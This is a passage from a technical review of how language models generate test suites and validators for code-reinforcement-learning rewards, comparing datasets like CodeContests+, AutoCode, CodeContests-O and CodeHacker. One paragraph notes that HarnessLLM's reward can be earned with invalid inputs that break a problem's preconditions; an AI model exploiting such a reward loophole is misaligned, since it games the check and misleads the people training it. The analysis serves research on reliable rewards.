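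More seeds don't help if the commands make uninformative inputs. In the garden generator, the types "line" and "block" have identical code, which places the important squares next to one another, starting from the top left corner. Eight of the 20 commands use one of these types. Adjacent squares are already connected, so the best plan covers only those squares. Three commands for tiny gardens have the same weakness. A program that covers the important squares but never connects them would therefore pass 11 of the 20 tests, whatever the seeds, and would almost certainly fail the other nine.

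The validator can't detect this weakness, because all 11 inputs are valid. Cai and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods for lacking outside feedback on how varied their tests are.

### A missed constraint and its repair

The language model also uses each problem's statement to write a validator for that problem. When an input breaks a constraint, the validator reports the constraint and, where possible, the line of the input that breaks it.

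The garden problem has a constraint that is easy to miss. Both *n* and *m* can be as large as 100, but their product can't exceed 200. Suppose the model forgets the product in its first version of the generator. The repair might then go like this:

1. For its largest test, the model writes the command `./gen -n 100 -m 100 -k 7 -type random`.
2. The generator checks that neither number exceeds 100 and outputs a garden of 10,000 squares.
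3. The validator finds both numbers in range, multiplies them, and stops with a message such as "line 1: n*m is 10000, must be at most 200".
4. The model receives this message, adds a check on the product to the generator, and changes the command to `./gen -n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type random`.
5. The validator accepts the new garden.

The process repeats until every input passes. The model also receives compiler errors and reports of generators that run too long.

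The printed generator does check the product, and six of its commands make gardens of exactly 200 squares. If the pipeline had just discarded the invalid garden in the example, the suite would have lost its largest test. A generator that misses a limit on total size produces invalid inputs mainly when the inputs are large, so discarding them removes the tests most likely to catch slow programs. Keeping the invalid garden would be worse, because a correct program might reserve memory for only 200 squares and crash on 10,000.

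### What the sample inputs can't test

Wang and colleagues observe that the model makes far fewer mistakes in validators than in generators, but some validators still crash or reject valid inputs. To find these, they run each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which are valid by definition. If the validator rejects a sample, the model gets the sample and the error message and tries again.

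This test can't reveal a constraint that the validator overlooks. The samples satisfy every constraint, so even a validator that accepted every input would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find such omissions. They expect a small number of invalid tests to remain but give no estimate. They list a 100% validation pass rate for CodeContests+, which is guaranteed because the same validators selected the tests.

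The example validator in CodeContests+ has two such omissions. In the problem, Color the Map Extreme, each country is a polygon, and the program must find the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring countries different colours. The statement allows at most 35 maps per input and forbids countries to overlap. The validator doesn't count the maps. To detect overlap, it checks only whether a corner of one country is strictly inside another or whether their borders cross. If two countries are the same square, their corners lie on each other's borders and their edges coincide without crossing, so the validator accepts them even though they overlap completely.

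Suppose a generator put five countries on the same square. Each would share a border with the other four, so a program that computes the minimum number of colours directly would print 5. But another correct program might rely on the four-colour theorem, by which four colours are always enough if countries like these don't overlap. It would check whether one, two or three colours suffice and otherwise print 4. The validator would accept this input, and whichever program differed from the reference would lose its reward.

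A second reading of the statement reduces such errors. If the model overlooked a given constraint 10% of the time when writing the generator and, independently, 10% of the time when writing the validator, it would miss the constraint both times in only 1% of cases. The true rate is probably higher, because a constraint that the statement only implies is easy to miss on both readings.

CodeContests+ also has a checker for every problem. If a problem has only one right answer, the model chooses from eight ready-made checkers. Otherwise it writes its own. To test a checker, Wang and colleagues give it the sample output twice, once as the program's answer and once as the reference's. This test is also one-sided, because a checker that merely compared the two texts would pass and then reject every right answer that differed from the reference's. Wang and colleagues report that faulty checkers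 mostly err by rejecting right answers.

### Results on known submissions

Wang and colleagues evaluated the new tests on the same 10,166 problems and 1.72 million labelled submissions they had used to audit CodeContests. This took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. They counted the problems whose TPR and TNR were both at least 0.9.

The smallest version of CodeContests+ had over 80% more problems with accurate test suites than CodeContests, with a quarter as many tests. The largest version had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. Increasing the number of tests from 25 to 98 therefore raised the number of accurate suites by only about a tenth, while running them takes about four times as much computation. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests for training and more for benchmarks.

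The small improvement is also weak evidence that the tests are mostly valid. Under an all-or-nothing rule, extra tests can only lower the TPR and raise the TNR. If many of the extra tests had been invalid, the larger versions would have lost more problems to a falling TPR than they gained. However, a command that breaks a constraint with one seed will often break it with every seed. Such a command would already have ruined the problem in the smallest version, so the larger versions would show no further loss.

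Some of the labels are wrong too. Codeforces problem 392D gives three lists of *n* numbers. The program must find the fewest numbers, in total, that can be taken from the fronts of the lists so that every distinct value is taken at least once. One generated test has *n* = 1 and three different numbers, so the answer is 3. A submission that had passed all the official tests printed 2. Rejecting this submission lowers the TPR in the evaluation, although it makes the reward more accurate.

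### Training a 32B model

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B on each dataset. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning, then used GRPO with a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise, which in GRPO is equivalent to using 1 and 0. The table shows average pass@1 over 15 attempts on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

| Difficulty | Trained on CodeContests | Trained on CodeContests+ | Gain |
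|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.007 |
| Medium | 0.786 | 0.812 | 0.026 |
| Hard | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.011 |
| All | 0.622 | 0.637 | 0.015 |

The better dataset led at all three levels. But Wang and colleagues report results from only one trained model per dataset, without error bars, and a difference of 1.5 points could arise between two runs on the same data. The agreement between levels adds limited support, because all the figures come from the same two models. Using fifteen attempts per problem reduces random variation in the evaluation but not in the training. They also give no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't compare the gain from better tests with the gain from the training itself.

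If the gain is real, it may not come from the new inputs. The CodeContests+ run had checkers and used only problems whose TPR and TNR were at least 0.9. It's unclear whether the other run used the same problems, because the paper says in one place that it did and in another that the comparison was with the original CodeContests. If it was with the original, the tests for about four in ten problems rejected nearly every correct program, and dropping those problems might have helped as much. Training on the old tests, restricted to problems that meet the same threshold, would show how much of the gain came from filtering.

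The training method may explain why the difference wasn't larger, given how poor the tests were in one run. According to the preprint, Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards groups in which every program gets the same reward and draws new ones. A problem whose tests reject every program therefore wastes computing time but doesn't affect the model.

### Klear-CodeTest: agreement instead of a validator

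In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), Fu, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou kept the repair loop but replaced the validator with two trusted solutions. They had a language model write two generators per problem, one for 80 regular inputs and one for 20 corner cases. They kept an input if both solutions gave the same output within the time and memory limits. Otherwise, the model received the error and revised the generator, for up to three rounds. The dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

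Running the solutions can reveal problems that a validator can't, such as an input on which one of them is wrong or too slow. But a disagreement between solutions can come from an invalid input, a bug in one solution, or a problem that allows several answers, so it isn't enough to determine what the model should repair.

As in HardTests, agreement between only two solutions is a weak defence against invalid inputs. Fu and colleagues list invalid inputs among the typical corner cases, though the printed prompt for regular inputs requires those inputs to follow the problem's rules.

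For problems with several correct answers, the model writes a checker, then reviews and corrects it. A checker counts as working if its pass rate is above 95% on 100 tests. Of 700 such problems, 334 had a working checker at first and 426 had one after the review, which left 39% without one. Roughly a quarter of contest problems need a custom checker, so if CodeContests+ had a similar failure rate, about one in ten of its problems would have a faulty checker.

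Fu and colleagues report a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8%, but their labelling method makes both figures questionable. They used programs written by three language models and, rather than rely on official verdicts, labelled a program correct if it passed three sets of tests, including their own. Every program labelled correct therefore passes their tests, so the TPR must be 100%, and the 91.4% must measure something else, perhaps precision. The TNR can count wrongful rejections as successes, because a correct program that fails an invalid test in their suite is labelled "wrong".

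Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 problems, once with tests from TACO and once with their own, and sampled 16 tests per problem from each source. These are the pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench problems from the same months as in the CodeContests+ experiment, in percent:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 66.9 | 21.5 | 54.1 |
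| TACO's tests | 98.5 | 69.7 | 26.0 | 57.3 |
| Klear-CodeTest | 98.6 | 72.3 | 27.5 | 59.1 |

Training with TACO's tests raised the overall score by 3.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the new tests. This comparison is fairer than that of Wang and colleagues because Fu and colleagues filtered both training sets, dropping every problem on which the model's pass rate was zero. This removes most problems with unusable tests. But each set was filtered using its own tests, so the two may contain different problems, and this experiment has no error bars either. The results suggest that better tests still help by a point or two after the worst test suites are removed.

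### AutoCode: testing the validator on near-valid inputs

Testing validators on invalid inputs as well as valid ones would make it easier to find those that overlook a constraint. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this. A language model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 *near-valid* ones, which are invalid but would become valid with a small change. The model also writes three validators, and *AutoCode* keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

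CodeContests+ gives the example of a problem whose input is three integers, *X*, *Y* and *K*. The program must fit two perpendicular line segments, each at least *K* long, in a box of width *X* and height *Y*. The statement guarantees that a solution exists. The input `4 4 5` is valid, because the two diagonals of the box are perpendicular and √32 ≈ 5.66 long. The input `4 4 6` is invalid, because no segment longer than a diagonal fits. Each number is within its stated range, so a validator that checked only the ranges would accept both inputs and score lower than one that checked whether a solution exists.

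Near-valid inputs help only if the model accounts for the constraint when it writes them. If it misses the guarantee altogether, it either won't write an input like `4 4 6` or will label it valid. The method is therefore better at finding constraints that the model identified but implemented badly, or that only some of the three validators check.

Zhou and colleagues generate inputs in three ways. First, where the format allows many small cases, they generate all of them. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, that might mean all 780 lists of one to four integers between −2 and 2. One of these, the list [−2, −1], exposes a program that starts with a maximum of 0. Second, they generate random and extreme inputs, such as numbers large enough to overflow. Third, they generate inputs designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit.

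They also cover *interactive problems*, which Wang and colleagues left out. In these problems, a program asks questions, for instance to guess a hidden number, and an *interactor* answers them and gives the verdict. The model adds small errors to the reference solution to produce several faulty programs, then writes three interactors. The best interactor is the one that accepts the reference solution and rejects the largest number of faulty programs. Unlike the sample tests in CodeContests+, this checks both for rejecting a correct program and for accepting a faulty one.

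Zhou and colleagues compared their tests with those in four older datasets on 7,538 problems that all four contain. They ran 26 human submissions per problem, half of them correct. The TPR and TNR below follow from the error rates they published, and *J* is again the TPR minus the false positive rate.

| Tests | TPR | TNR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 0.46 |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 0.60 |
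| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 0.62 |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 0.62 |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 0.82 |

The comparison supports the claim that CodeContests+ improves on CodeContests, and the improvement is almost entirely in the TPR. The TNR is slightly lower, so the new inputs were no better at catching wrong programs than AlphaCode's mutated ones, perhaps partly because the old suites reject so many programs of every kind. The TPR of 54% for CodeContests is more consistent with the audit by Wang and colleagues, which implies an average of at most about 65%, than with the 85% that Cai and colleagues measured.

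A TPR of 68% is still poor for tests that have all passed a validator. The validators may have missed some constraints. Zhou and colleagues may also not have used the checkers that come with CodeContests+; they don't report whether they did. If they compared outputs as plain text, correct programs could fail on the quarter of problems with several right answers. That would explain most of the shortfall, and also how TACO, which has neither validators nor checkers, got a higher TPR.

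AutoCode did much better on a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, with a TPR of 98.8% and a TNR of 98.7%. This set includes interactive problems, and Zhou and colleagues consider it harder. But they used the newer GPT-5 instead of o3, and judged programs written by language models instead of old human submissions. Some of the old submissions may no longer run as they did on the contest site, which would lower the TPR of every suite in the table. The 98.8% is therefore not comparable with the 68.4% for CodeContests+. Zhou and colleagues couldn't run the older methods on the recent problems.

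A quarter of the programs in the recent set were correct. At that rate, about 96% of the programs that AutoCode's tests accept are correct. The remaining errors are concentrated in a minority of problems. With 33 programs per problem and an error rate of 1.3%, independent errors would leave about 65% of problems without a wrong verdict, but the actual figure is 85.6%.

Testing the validators contributed little to these results. When Zhou and colleagues skipped the selection among three validators, the share of correct programs that the tests rejected rose from 1.2% to 1.3%, well within the margin of error. Skipping the selection among checkers raised it to 1.4%, while removing their improvements to the prompts raised it to 2.9%. They argue that the selection matters more for weaker models, but they don't report a test of that.

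## Refining generators on wrong programs that still pass

A validator can reject invalid inputs, but it can't detect valid ones that test too little, like many of those for the garden problem in CodeContests+. Running wrong programs shows which tests catch errors. If a program that the contest site rejected passes the whole suite, the suite is missing a test, and the program's code is a good clue to what that test should be. HardTests had a language model imagine such programs. Several methods from 2026 run real wrong programs, show the model those that pass, have it revise its tests, and repeat.

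### One round of the loop

The loop tries to reduce the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts:

*R* = (number of wrong programs that pass every test) / (number of wrong programs)

This is the false positive rate, or 1 − TNR, on a fixed pool of programs. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the near-miss rate.

Suppose the task is to print the length of the longest run of equal numbers in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. There are five wrong programs, and the generator has made two tests so far, 2 2 1 3 1 and 1 3 3 2 1. The table shows what each program prints on these tests and on two later ones.

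| Program | Mistake | 2 2 1 3 1 | 1 3 3 2 1 | 1 2 2 2 | 5 5 1 5 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A | Ignores a run at the end of the list | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| B | Counts a number wherever it appears | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| C | Measures only the first run | 2 | **1** | **1** | 2 |
| D | Restarts its count at 0 instead of 1 | 2 | **1** | **2** | 2 |
| E | Too slow on long runs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

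One round might go like this:

1. The software runs all five programs on the first two tests. C and D fail the second test, while A, B and E pass both, so *R* is 3/5, or 60%.
2. The model receives the generator, its tests and the code of A, B and E. It notices that A updates its answer only when a run ends, and that B doesn't check whether equal numbers are adjacent.
3. It adds two options to the generator. One puts the longest run at the end of the list, and the other repeats a number in separate places. They produce the last two tests in the table.
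4. The software runs the programs again. A fails the third test and B the fourth. Only E still passes, so *R* is 1/5, or 20%.

Program E measures the run again from every position, which takes about five billion steps on 100,000 equal numbers. The next round could catch it by giving the generator an option to produce very long runs.

*R* is a poor target by itself, because a single test that every program fails brings it to zero. The loop must therefore also run correct programs and treat their failures as evidence against the test.

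### CodeContests-O

Cai and colleagues ran this loop with GPT-5 on 11,682 CodeContests problems, with an average of 309 correct and 594 wrong submissions per problem. To save computation, they started from the generators in CodeContests+. GPT-5 first edited each generator and wrote new commands for it without feedback. It then received a report listing the correct programs that failed, the wrong programs that passed, and any errors from the generator or the reference solution.

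GPT-5 replies with three lists: edits to the generator, commands to remove and commands to add. Each edit quotes a fragment of the generator and gives its replacement, and the pipeline skips the edit if the quote doesn't match exactly. To keep the prompts short, Cai and colleagues replace very long inputs with the commands that made them. They also delete earlier drafts, so the latest generator appears in the prompt as the model's first answer.

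The loop stops when the suite reaches a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%, or after three rounds. These thresholds are fairly loose, so for a problem with 594 wrong programs, the loop can stop while 59 still pass.

The table gives the average TPR and TNR, and *J*, the TPR minus the false positive rate, calculated from them.

| Tests | TPR | TNR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.18% | 81.52% | 0.67 |
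| HardTests | 68.06% | 89.17% | 0.57 |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 85.68% | 86.03% | 0.72 |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 83.84% | 89.35% | 0.73 |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.04% | 89.42% | 0.75 |
| CodeContests-O, after round 1 | 89.20% | 89.62% | 0.79 |
| CodeContests-O, after round 2 | 89.35% | 90.30% | 0.80 |
| CodeContests-O, after round 3 | 89.37% | 90.89% | 0.80 |

The final suites have the highest TPR and TNR in the table, and they average 40 tests per problem, compared with 97 for the largest version of CodeContests+. Feedback accounts for only part of the lead, since GPT-5's first edits matched that version's TNR before the model was given any program's results.

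The three rounds then reduced *R* only from 10.6% to 9.1%. The share of correct programs that the tests rejected fell more, from 14.0% to 10.6%, with nearly all of the drop in the first round. Deleting a command that makes correct programs fail is probably easier than working out why a wrong program passes. Even so, the average TPR remains below the 95% threshold, so at least 6% of the problems used up their three rounds without reaching it.

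Cai and colleagues measured these rates on the same pool of programs that supplied the feedback, so the 90.89% is likely higher than it would be on new programs. The inflation is probably small, since the TNR rose by only 1.5 points during the loop.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset with GRPO. The model started with a pass@1 of 25.1% on LiveCodeBench, after a first stage of training on worked solutions. Training on CodeContests-O raised this to 34.6%, compared with 29.6% for the largest version of CodeContests+, 27.1% for CodeContests and 26.5% for HardTests. The five-point lead is large, but the other scores don't follow test quality. CodeContests produced a slightly better model than the smallest version of CodeContests+ (26.5%), even though CodeContests has a lower *J*. Some of these differences must be due to chance or to something other than the tests, and part of the five-point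 lead may be too.

### CodeHacker: attacking the validator first

If the validator is wrong, the loop can reward the model for invalid tests. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model attack the validator before it attacks any submissions. The model reads the problem's constraints and the validator's code, then writes one invalid input that the validator might accept and one unusual but valid input that it might reject. If either attack works, the model rewrites the validator with both inputs as examples. This repeats until a set number of attacks in a row have failed. AutoCode also ran validators on invalid inputs, but only to choose the best of three.

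Two of the repaired validators came from CodeContests+. In Codeforces problem 309C, memory blocks have sizes from 2⁰ to 2²⁹. The validator allowed exponents from 1 to 60, so it rejected the smallest block and accepted blocks that were far too large. In problem 177C2, a network of up to 2,000 people has at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator accepted up to nearly two million pairs, the mathematical maximum, so a correct program written for the stated limit could run out of time.

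The model tries to make the checker fail in the same way, using a wrong output that looks right and a right output that looks unusual. A mistake in these tests would make a good checker worse, so the model uses small inputs and derives the right output step by step, and a second model reviews the result. Experts had to write or repair a validator or checker by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems.

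The repaired validators provide the estimate of test validity that Wang and colleagues couldn't give for their own dataset. On a sample of 2,000 problems, they accepted 99.7% of the tests in CodeContests+, 97.3% in HardTests, 81.8% in TACO and 71.4% in CodeContests. Shi and colleagues then removed the invalid tests and ran the programs with the compilers that Codeforces uses. After these changes, HardTests accepted 98% of the correct programs on ordinary problems and 87% on problems that need a special checker. Its edge cases were still in the suite, so they can't explain the 68% that Cai and colleagues measured.

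After the tools are repaired, the model attacks submissions that passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed on the contest site. It can run the submission on small inputs to test for a suspected bug, and use Python to calculate, for example, whether a number will overflow. It then writes a C++ generator for the full-sized input. A *hack* succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it and the submission fails.

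One module targets programs that compare strings by their hashes, numbers that a fixed formula calculates from the characters. Two different strings can have the same hash, and the program then treats them as equal. If a hash has about four billion possible values, 75,000 random strings have an even chance of including two with the same hash. For hashes with more values, the module calculates such a pair directly from the formula. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used hashes of this kind, but the module made all of them fail. Random tests that don't target the formula would almost never do so.

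The next table shows the effect of each step on the 1,000 problems with special checkers. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change to CodeContests+ | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| Invalid tests removed | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| Checkers repaired | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| Successful hacks added | 96.38% | 96.05% |

Removing the invalid tests lowered the TNR slightly, because a few wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs. The hacks then caught about 75% of the wrong programs that still passed. The best single model broke only 65% of its targets, so some hacks written for one program probably catch others too, unless Shi and colleagues pooled hacks from several models. The 96% TNR was measured partly on programs the hacks were written to break, so it may be lower on new programs.

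The hacks reject a few more of the programs labelled correct. Shi and colleagues argue that these programs have bugs that earlier tests missed. Faulty tests could also raise the rejection rate, but experts checked 600 randomly chosen hacks and found all of them valid, so probably fewer than 0.5% of the hacks are invalid.

### Invented problems

The first two methods get wrong programs from contest sites. A newly invented problem has no submissions, so Zheng and colleagues have a language model write the wrong programs. Their method breaks existing problems into elements, such as the data type and the main operation, and recombines them into new ones. For example, it turned a task about comparing binary strings into one about finding the largest defect score in every stretch of a roll of fabric. The model writes a reference solution and a generator, then several *near-miss solutions* that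 ignore an edge case or make a false assumption. It revises the generator until *R* falls below a threshold or stops changing.

On 5,000 invented problems, the loop raised the average number of tests from 14.75 to 34.78. A language model's rating of the tests, based on their variety and coverage of edge cases, rose from 72.9 to 81.4. Neither figure measures how many wrong programs the tests catch.

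The reference solutions are a weak point. To check them, Zheng and colleagues ran their procedure on 300 LiveCodeBench problems for which they had trustworthy tests. For 160 of these, the model's solution agreed with the model's own tests, but about 15 of the 160 solutions failed the trustworthy tests. If invented problems have a similar error rate, nearly one in ten has a wrong reference solution. The loop can make the damage worse when the reference is wrong, because it looks for inputs on which the near-miss solutions differ from the reference, and on some of these the near-miss solution may be correct.

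Training on the 5,000 problems raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on recent LiveCodeBench problems from 16.2% to 25.4%. Training on 5,000 TACO problems raised it to 22.6%. But the two runs used different problems as well as different tests, so they don't show what the loop contributed.

### Choosing tests by the programs they catch

A loop that keeps adding tests can end up with many that catch the same programs. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, group the tests by which programs they catch and take some from each group. Their dataset, RobustTests, extends CodeContests+.

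RobustTests also starts with wrong programs from a language model, but it keeps a program only if it passes some of the original tests and fails others. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, it keeps one. In the longest-run example, these rules would discard A, B and E, because they pass both original tests, and keep either C or D. RobustTests therefore uses only wrong programs that the original tests already catch. The new tests may also catch wrong programs that the original tests miss, but the method doesn't target them.

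The model reads batches of these programs and writes inputs to break them. A validator removes invalid inputs, and the pipeline drops any test that no faulty program fails. The pipeline then records which programs passed each remaining test as a list of zeros and ones, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists.

The last three tests in the longest-run table catch different programs among A to D. The test 1 3 3 2 1 catches C and D, 1 2 2 2 catches A, C and D, and 5 5 1 5 5 catches only B. The first two tests differ only on A, while the second and third differ on all four programs. If only two tests can be kept, the method would group the first two and keep one of them, along with the third. If it keeps 1 3 3 2 1, program A passes both remaining tests. The set-cover method from EvalPlus would avoid this, because it requires the smaller suite to catch every program that the full suite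 catches.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with different test suites, capped at about 40 tests per problem. These are the LiveCodeBench scores. All runs except the last used an all-or-nothing reward.

| Tests used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| HardTests | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 |
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 |
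| RobustTests, without the validator | 66.02 |
| RobustTests, without clustering | 66.82 |
| RobustTests, without the new tests | 66.91 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 |
| RobustTests, with partial credit | 68.39 |

The paper's headline gain of three points over CodeContests+ includes the effect of partial credit. When both use the same reward, the gain is 2.4 points, and the lead over CodeContests-O is 1.6 points. CodeContests-O leads CodeContests+ by only 0.8 points here, much less than in the experiment by Cai and colleagues. Better tests may help the larger model less, or the earlier result may have been partly luck.

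Removing the validator lowered the score by 1.8 points, more than the lead over CodeContests-O. This is unusually direct evidence that invalid inputs harm training, although it too comes from comparing single scores. The validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, and manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. If invalid tests were spread evenly and each failed a correct program half the time, only 13% of correct programs would pass 40 tests. Training could hardly have gone so well at that rate, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in some problems, or most of them must rarely fail correct programs.

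Partial credit reduces the remaining harm from bad tests. A program that passes every test gets 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets a tenth of its pass rate. If one of 40 tests is bad and a correct program fails only that test, it gets about 0.1. This is far below the 1.1 it should get, but above the 0.05 for a program that passes half the tests. Partial credit added 0.6 points with the validator and 1.2 without it.

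### How often models expose a given bug

These methods depend on how well a model can turn a surviving program into a test that breaks it. This takes more than writing valid inputs. TCGBench, a 2025 benchmark by Cao and colleagues, separates the two skills. One task is to write a generator whose inputs are valid, and the other is to write one that exposes the bug in a given program. According to a survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it has 208 problems from Chinese contests, with five programs each for judging the tests. (A larger benchmark with the same name, from *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), has 1,840 problems and an average of about 37 wrong submissions for each.)

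Shi and colleagues provide newer scores for the second skill. The table shows the share of surviving submissions that each model broke.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

Reasoning roughly doubles or triples the success rate. Feedback on failed attempts matters less. When Shi and colleagues removed it, GPT-5-Mini's rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6%. Even the best model in this experiment failed to expose a third of the bugs, though newer models would probably do better.

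A much smaller model can learn the skill. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on about 12,000 faulty programs, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The model is given the task and the faulty program, but not the reference solution, and writes a *harness*, which consists of functions that generate inputs and a function that checks the outputs. The reward is 1 if the reference solution passes the harness and the faulty program fails it. If the checking function gets a verdict wrong but at least one input makes the two programs give different outputs, the reward is 0.1. Otherwise it is 0.

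The reward treats an input as valid if the reference runs on it without crashing. The model can therefore earn the 0.1 with an input that breaks the precondition, such as an unsorted list on which binary search and a scan disagree. To use the generated inputs in a code reward, a trainer would need to add a validator.

### Bugs from outside the pool

A generator tuned on known wrong programs may catch only the mistakes those programs make. CodeContests-O, for example, learns from human submissions, but a reward has to score programs written by models. Models make different mistakes, as the HardTests evaluation showed for slow programs.

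In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that training a test writer on a fixed set of bugs limits what it can learn. Whenever their test writer catches a faulty program, they search for a harder bug by sampling new solutions from GPT-4o-mini and looking for one that passes the latest test but fails a human-written test suite. They don't ask GPT-4o-mini for bugs, because deliberate mistakes may not resemble natural ones. Their 7B model wrote a correct, bug-exposing test in 37% of attempts, compared with 16% for an earlier method. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the faulty programs in the evaluation, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on bugs from another source. The training also excludes any bug that the human-written suite misses.

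Liu and colleagues tested HarnessLLM on programs from Qwen3-14B, which had supplied none of its training bugs. They also tested it on new programs from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had supplied some of those bugs. The table shows the share of attempts that correctly exposed the bug, on problems from LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

| Test writer | LiveCodeBench, known source | LiveCodeBench, new source | Codeforces, known source | Codeforces, new source |
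|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 55.1% | 22.4% | 54.8% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, worked examples only | 42.1% | 16.3% | 46.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 37.2% | 74.4% | 37.9% |

The trained model's success rate drops by about half on the new source, Qwen3-14B. This source is better at programming, and its bugs are harder for any model to find. The success rate of Qwen3-32B, which was not trained on either source, drops by a similar amount. The trained model's lead over Qwen3-32B is therefore a fairer measure. On LiveCodeBench, the lead is 14.8 points for both sources, so what the model learned carried over fully. On Codeforces, the lead shrinks from 19.6 points to 5.6, so much of the benefit there was specific to the familiar source or to easier bugs.

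The results from EvalPlus are more encouraging. The small test suite chosen using only wrong programs from other models also caught most of the GPT-4 programs that the full suite rejected.

None of the four refined datasets has a comparable test on wrong programs that were not used in tuning. Their outside evidence comes from training models with their tests. The comparison by Shi and colleagues is among the more useful because they trained on Codeforces problems and tested on AtCoder problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 122 of 287 problems on the first attempt. After training with the CodeContests+ tests, it solved 126, and after training with the hacks added, it solved 134. The gain of eight problems from adding the hacks is modest, could be partly luck, and is only indirect evidence of whether the tests catch new kinds of bug.

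A direct test would take little work, since Cai and colleagues have nearly 600 wrong programs per problem and could tune on half of them and measure *R* on the rest. A random split would make the test too easy, because contestants repeat one another's mistakes and both halves would contain the same bugs. A better split would group the programs by the tests they fail, much as Zhang and colleagues group tests, and keep whole groups out of the tuning.

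## DMC-Optim: inputs for rewards that measure speed

The test suites so far check only whether a program finishes within the time limit. A reward for training a model to write fast code must also rank correct programs by running time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the French research institute Inria introduce DMC-Optim, a dataset for such rewards. It is named after DeepMind's CodeContests, which supplied the problems.

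### Why short tests can't rank programs

On the original CodeContests tests, correct Python solutions ran for 0.088 seconds on average. Much of that time is probably startup overhead, which is the same for efficient and inefficient programs.

Suppose the fixed overhead is 60 milliseconds, and on a small input program A needs another 5 milliseconds and program B another 10. When Chambon and colleagues timed the same program on the same test repeatedly, the results had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds. With that much noise, B would appear faster than A in about 39% of single comparisons. On an input 100 times as large, if both programs take time proportional to its size, A needs 0.56 seconds and B 1.06, and noise will almost never reverse the order. Averaging over many short tests would also help if the noise in each test were independent, but a busy server slows all of one program's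 tests together.

Measured speed also depends on the machine. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the machines that were also training the model. When they reran unchanged programs there, a program's percentile rank among human solutions had a standard deviation of 11 points. The standard deviation was 2 points on a separate service that reserved processors for each program.

### Size and difficulty

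Larger inputs can help, but they don't always make a program run longer. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Codeforces problem 633A. The input is three integers, with *a* and *b* at most 100 and *c* at most 10,000, and the program must decide whether *ax* + *by* = *c* has a solution in non-negative integers.

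A slow program might try every *x* from 0 upwards and, for each one, every *y* until the sum exceeds *c*. On the input `1 1 10000`, it finds *x* = 0 and *y* = 10,000 after about 10,000 attempts. The input `2 2 9999` is one character shorter, but it has no solution because the left side is always even, so the program makes about 12.5 million attempts before it gives up.

Yang and colleagues' tool, WEDGE, searches for such inputs in four steps:

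1. It runs a solution on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes much longer.
2. A language model compares how often each line ran and writes a condition that seems to make the program slow, such as "this list is in reverse order", which is the worst case for some versions of quicksort.
3. The model inserts the condition into the program as an "if".
4. A fuzzer that favours inputs reaching new branches searches for inputs that meet the condition.

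The condition can be about a variable deep inside the program, so the model doesn't have to work out which input would satisfy it. But WEDGE needs an hour of fuzzing per solution. *TRACE* (2026), which tests the speed of translated code, instead has a language model write input generators over several rounds. Each later prompt includes examples from the previous round to steer the model towards more demanding inputs.

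Chambon and colleagues use a simpler method. They ask for large inputs once and don't search for the worst case.

### From 12,275 problems to 2,723

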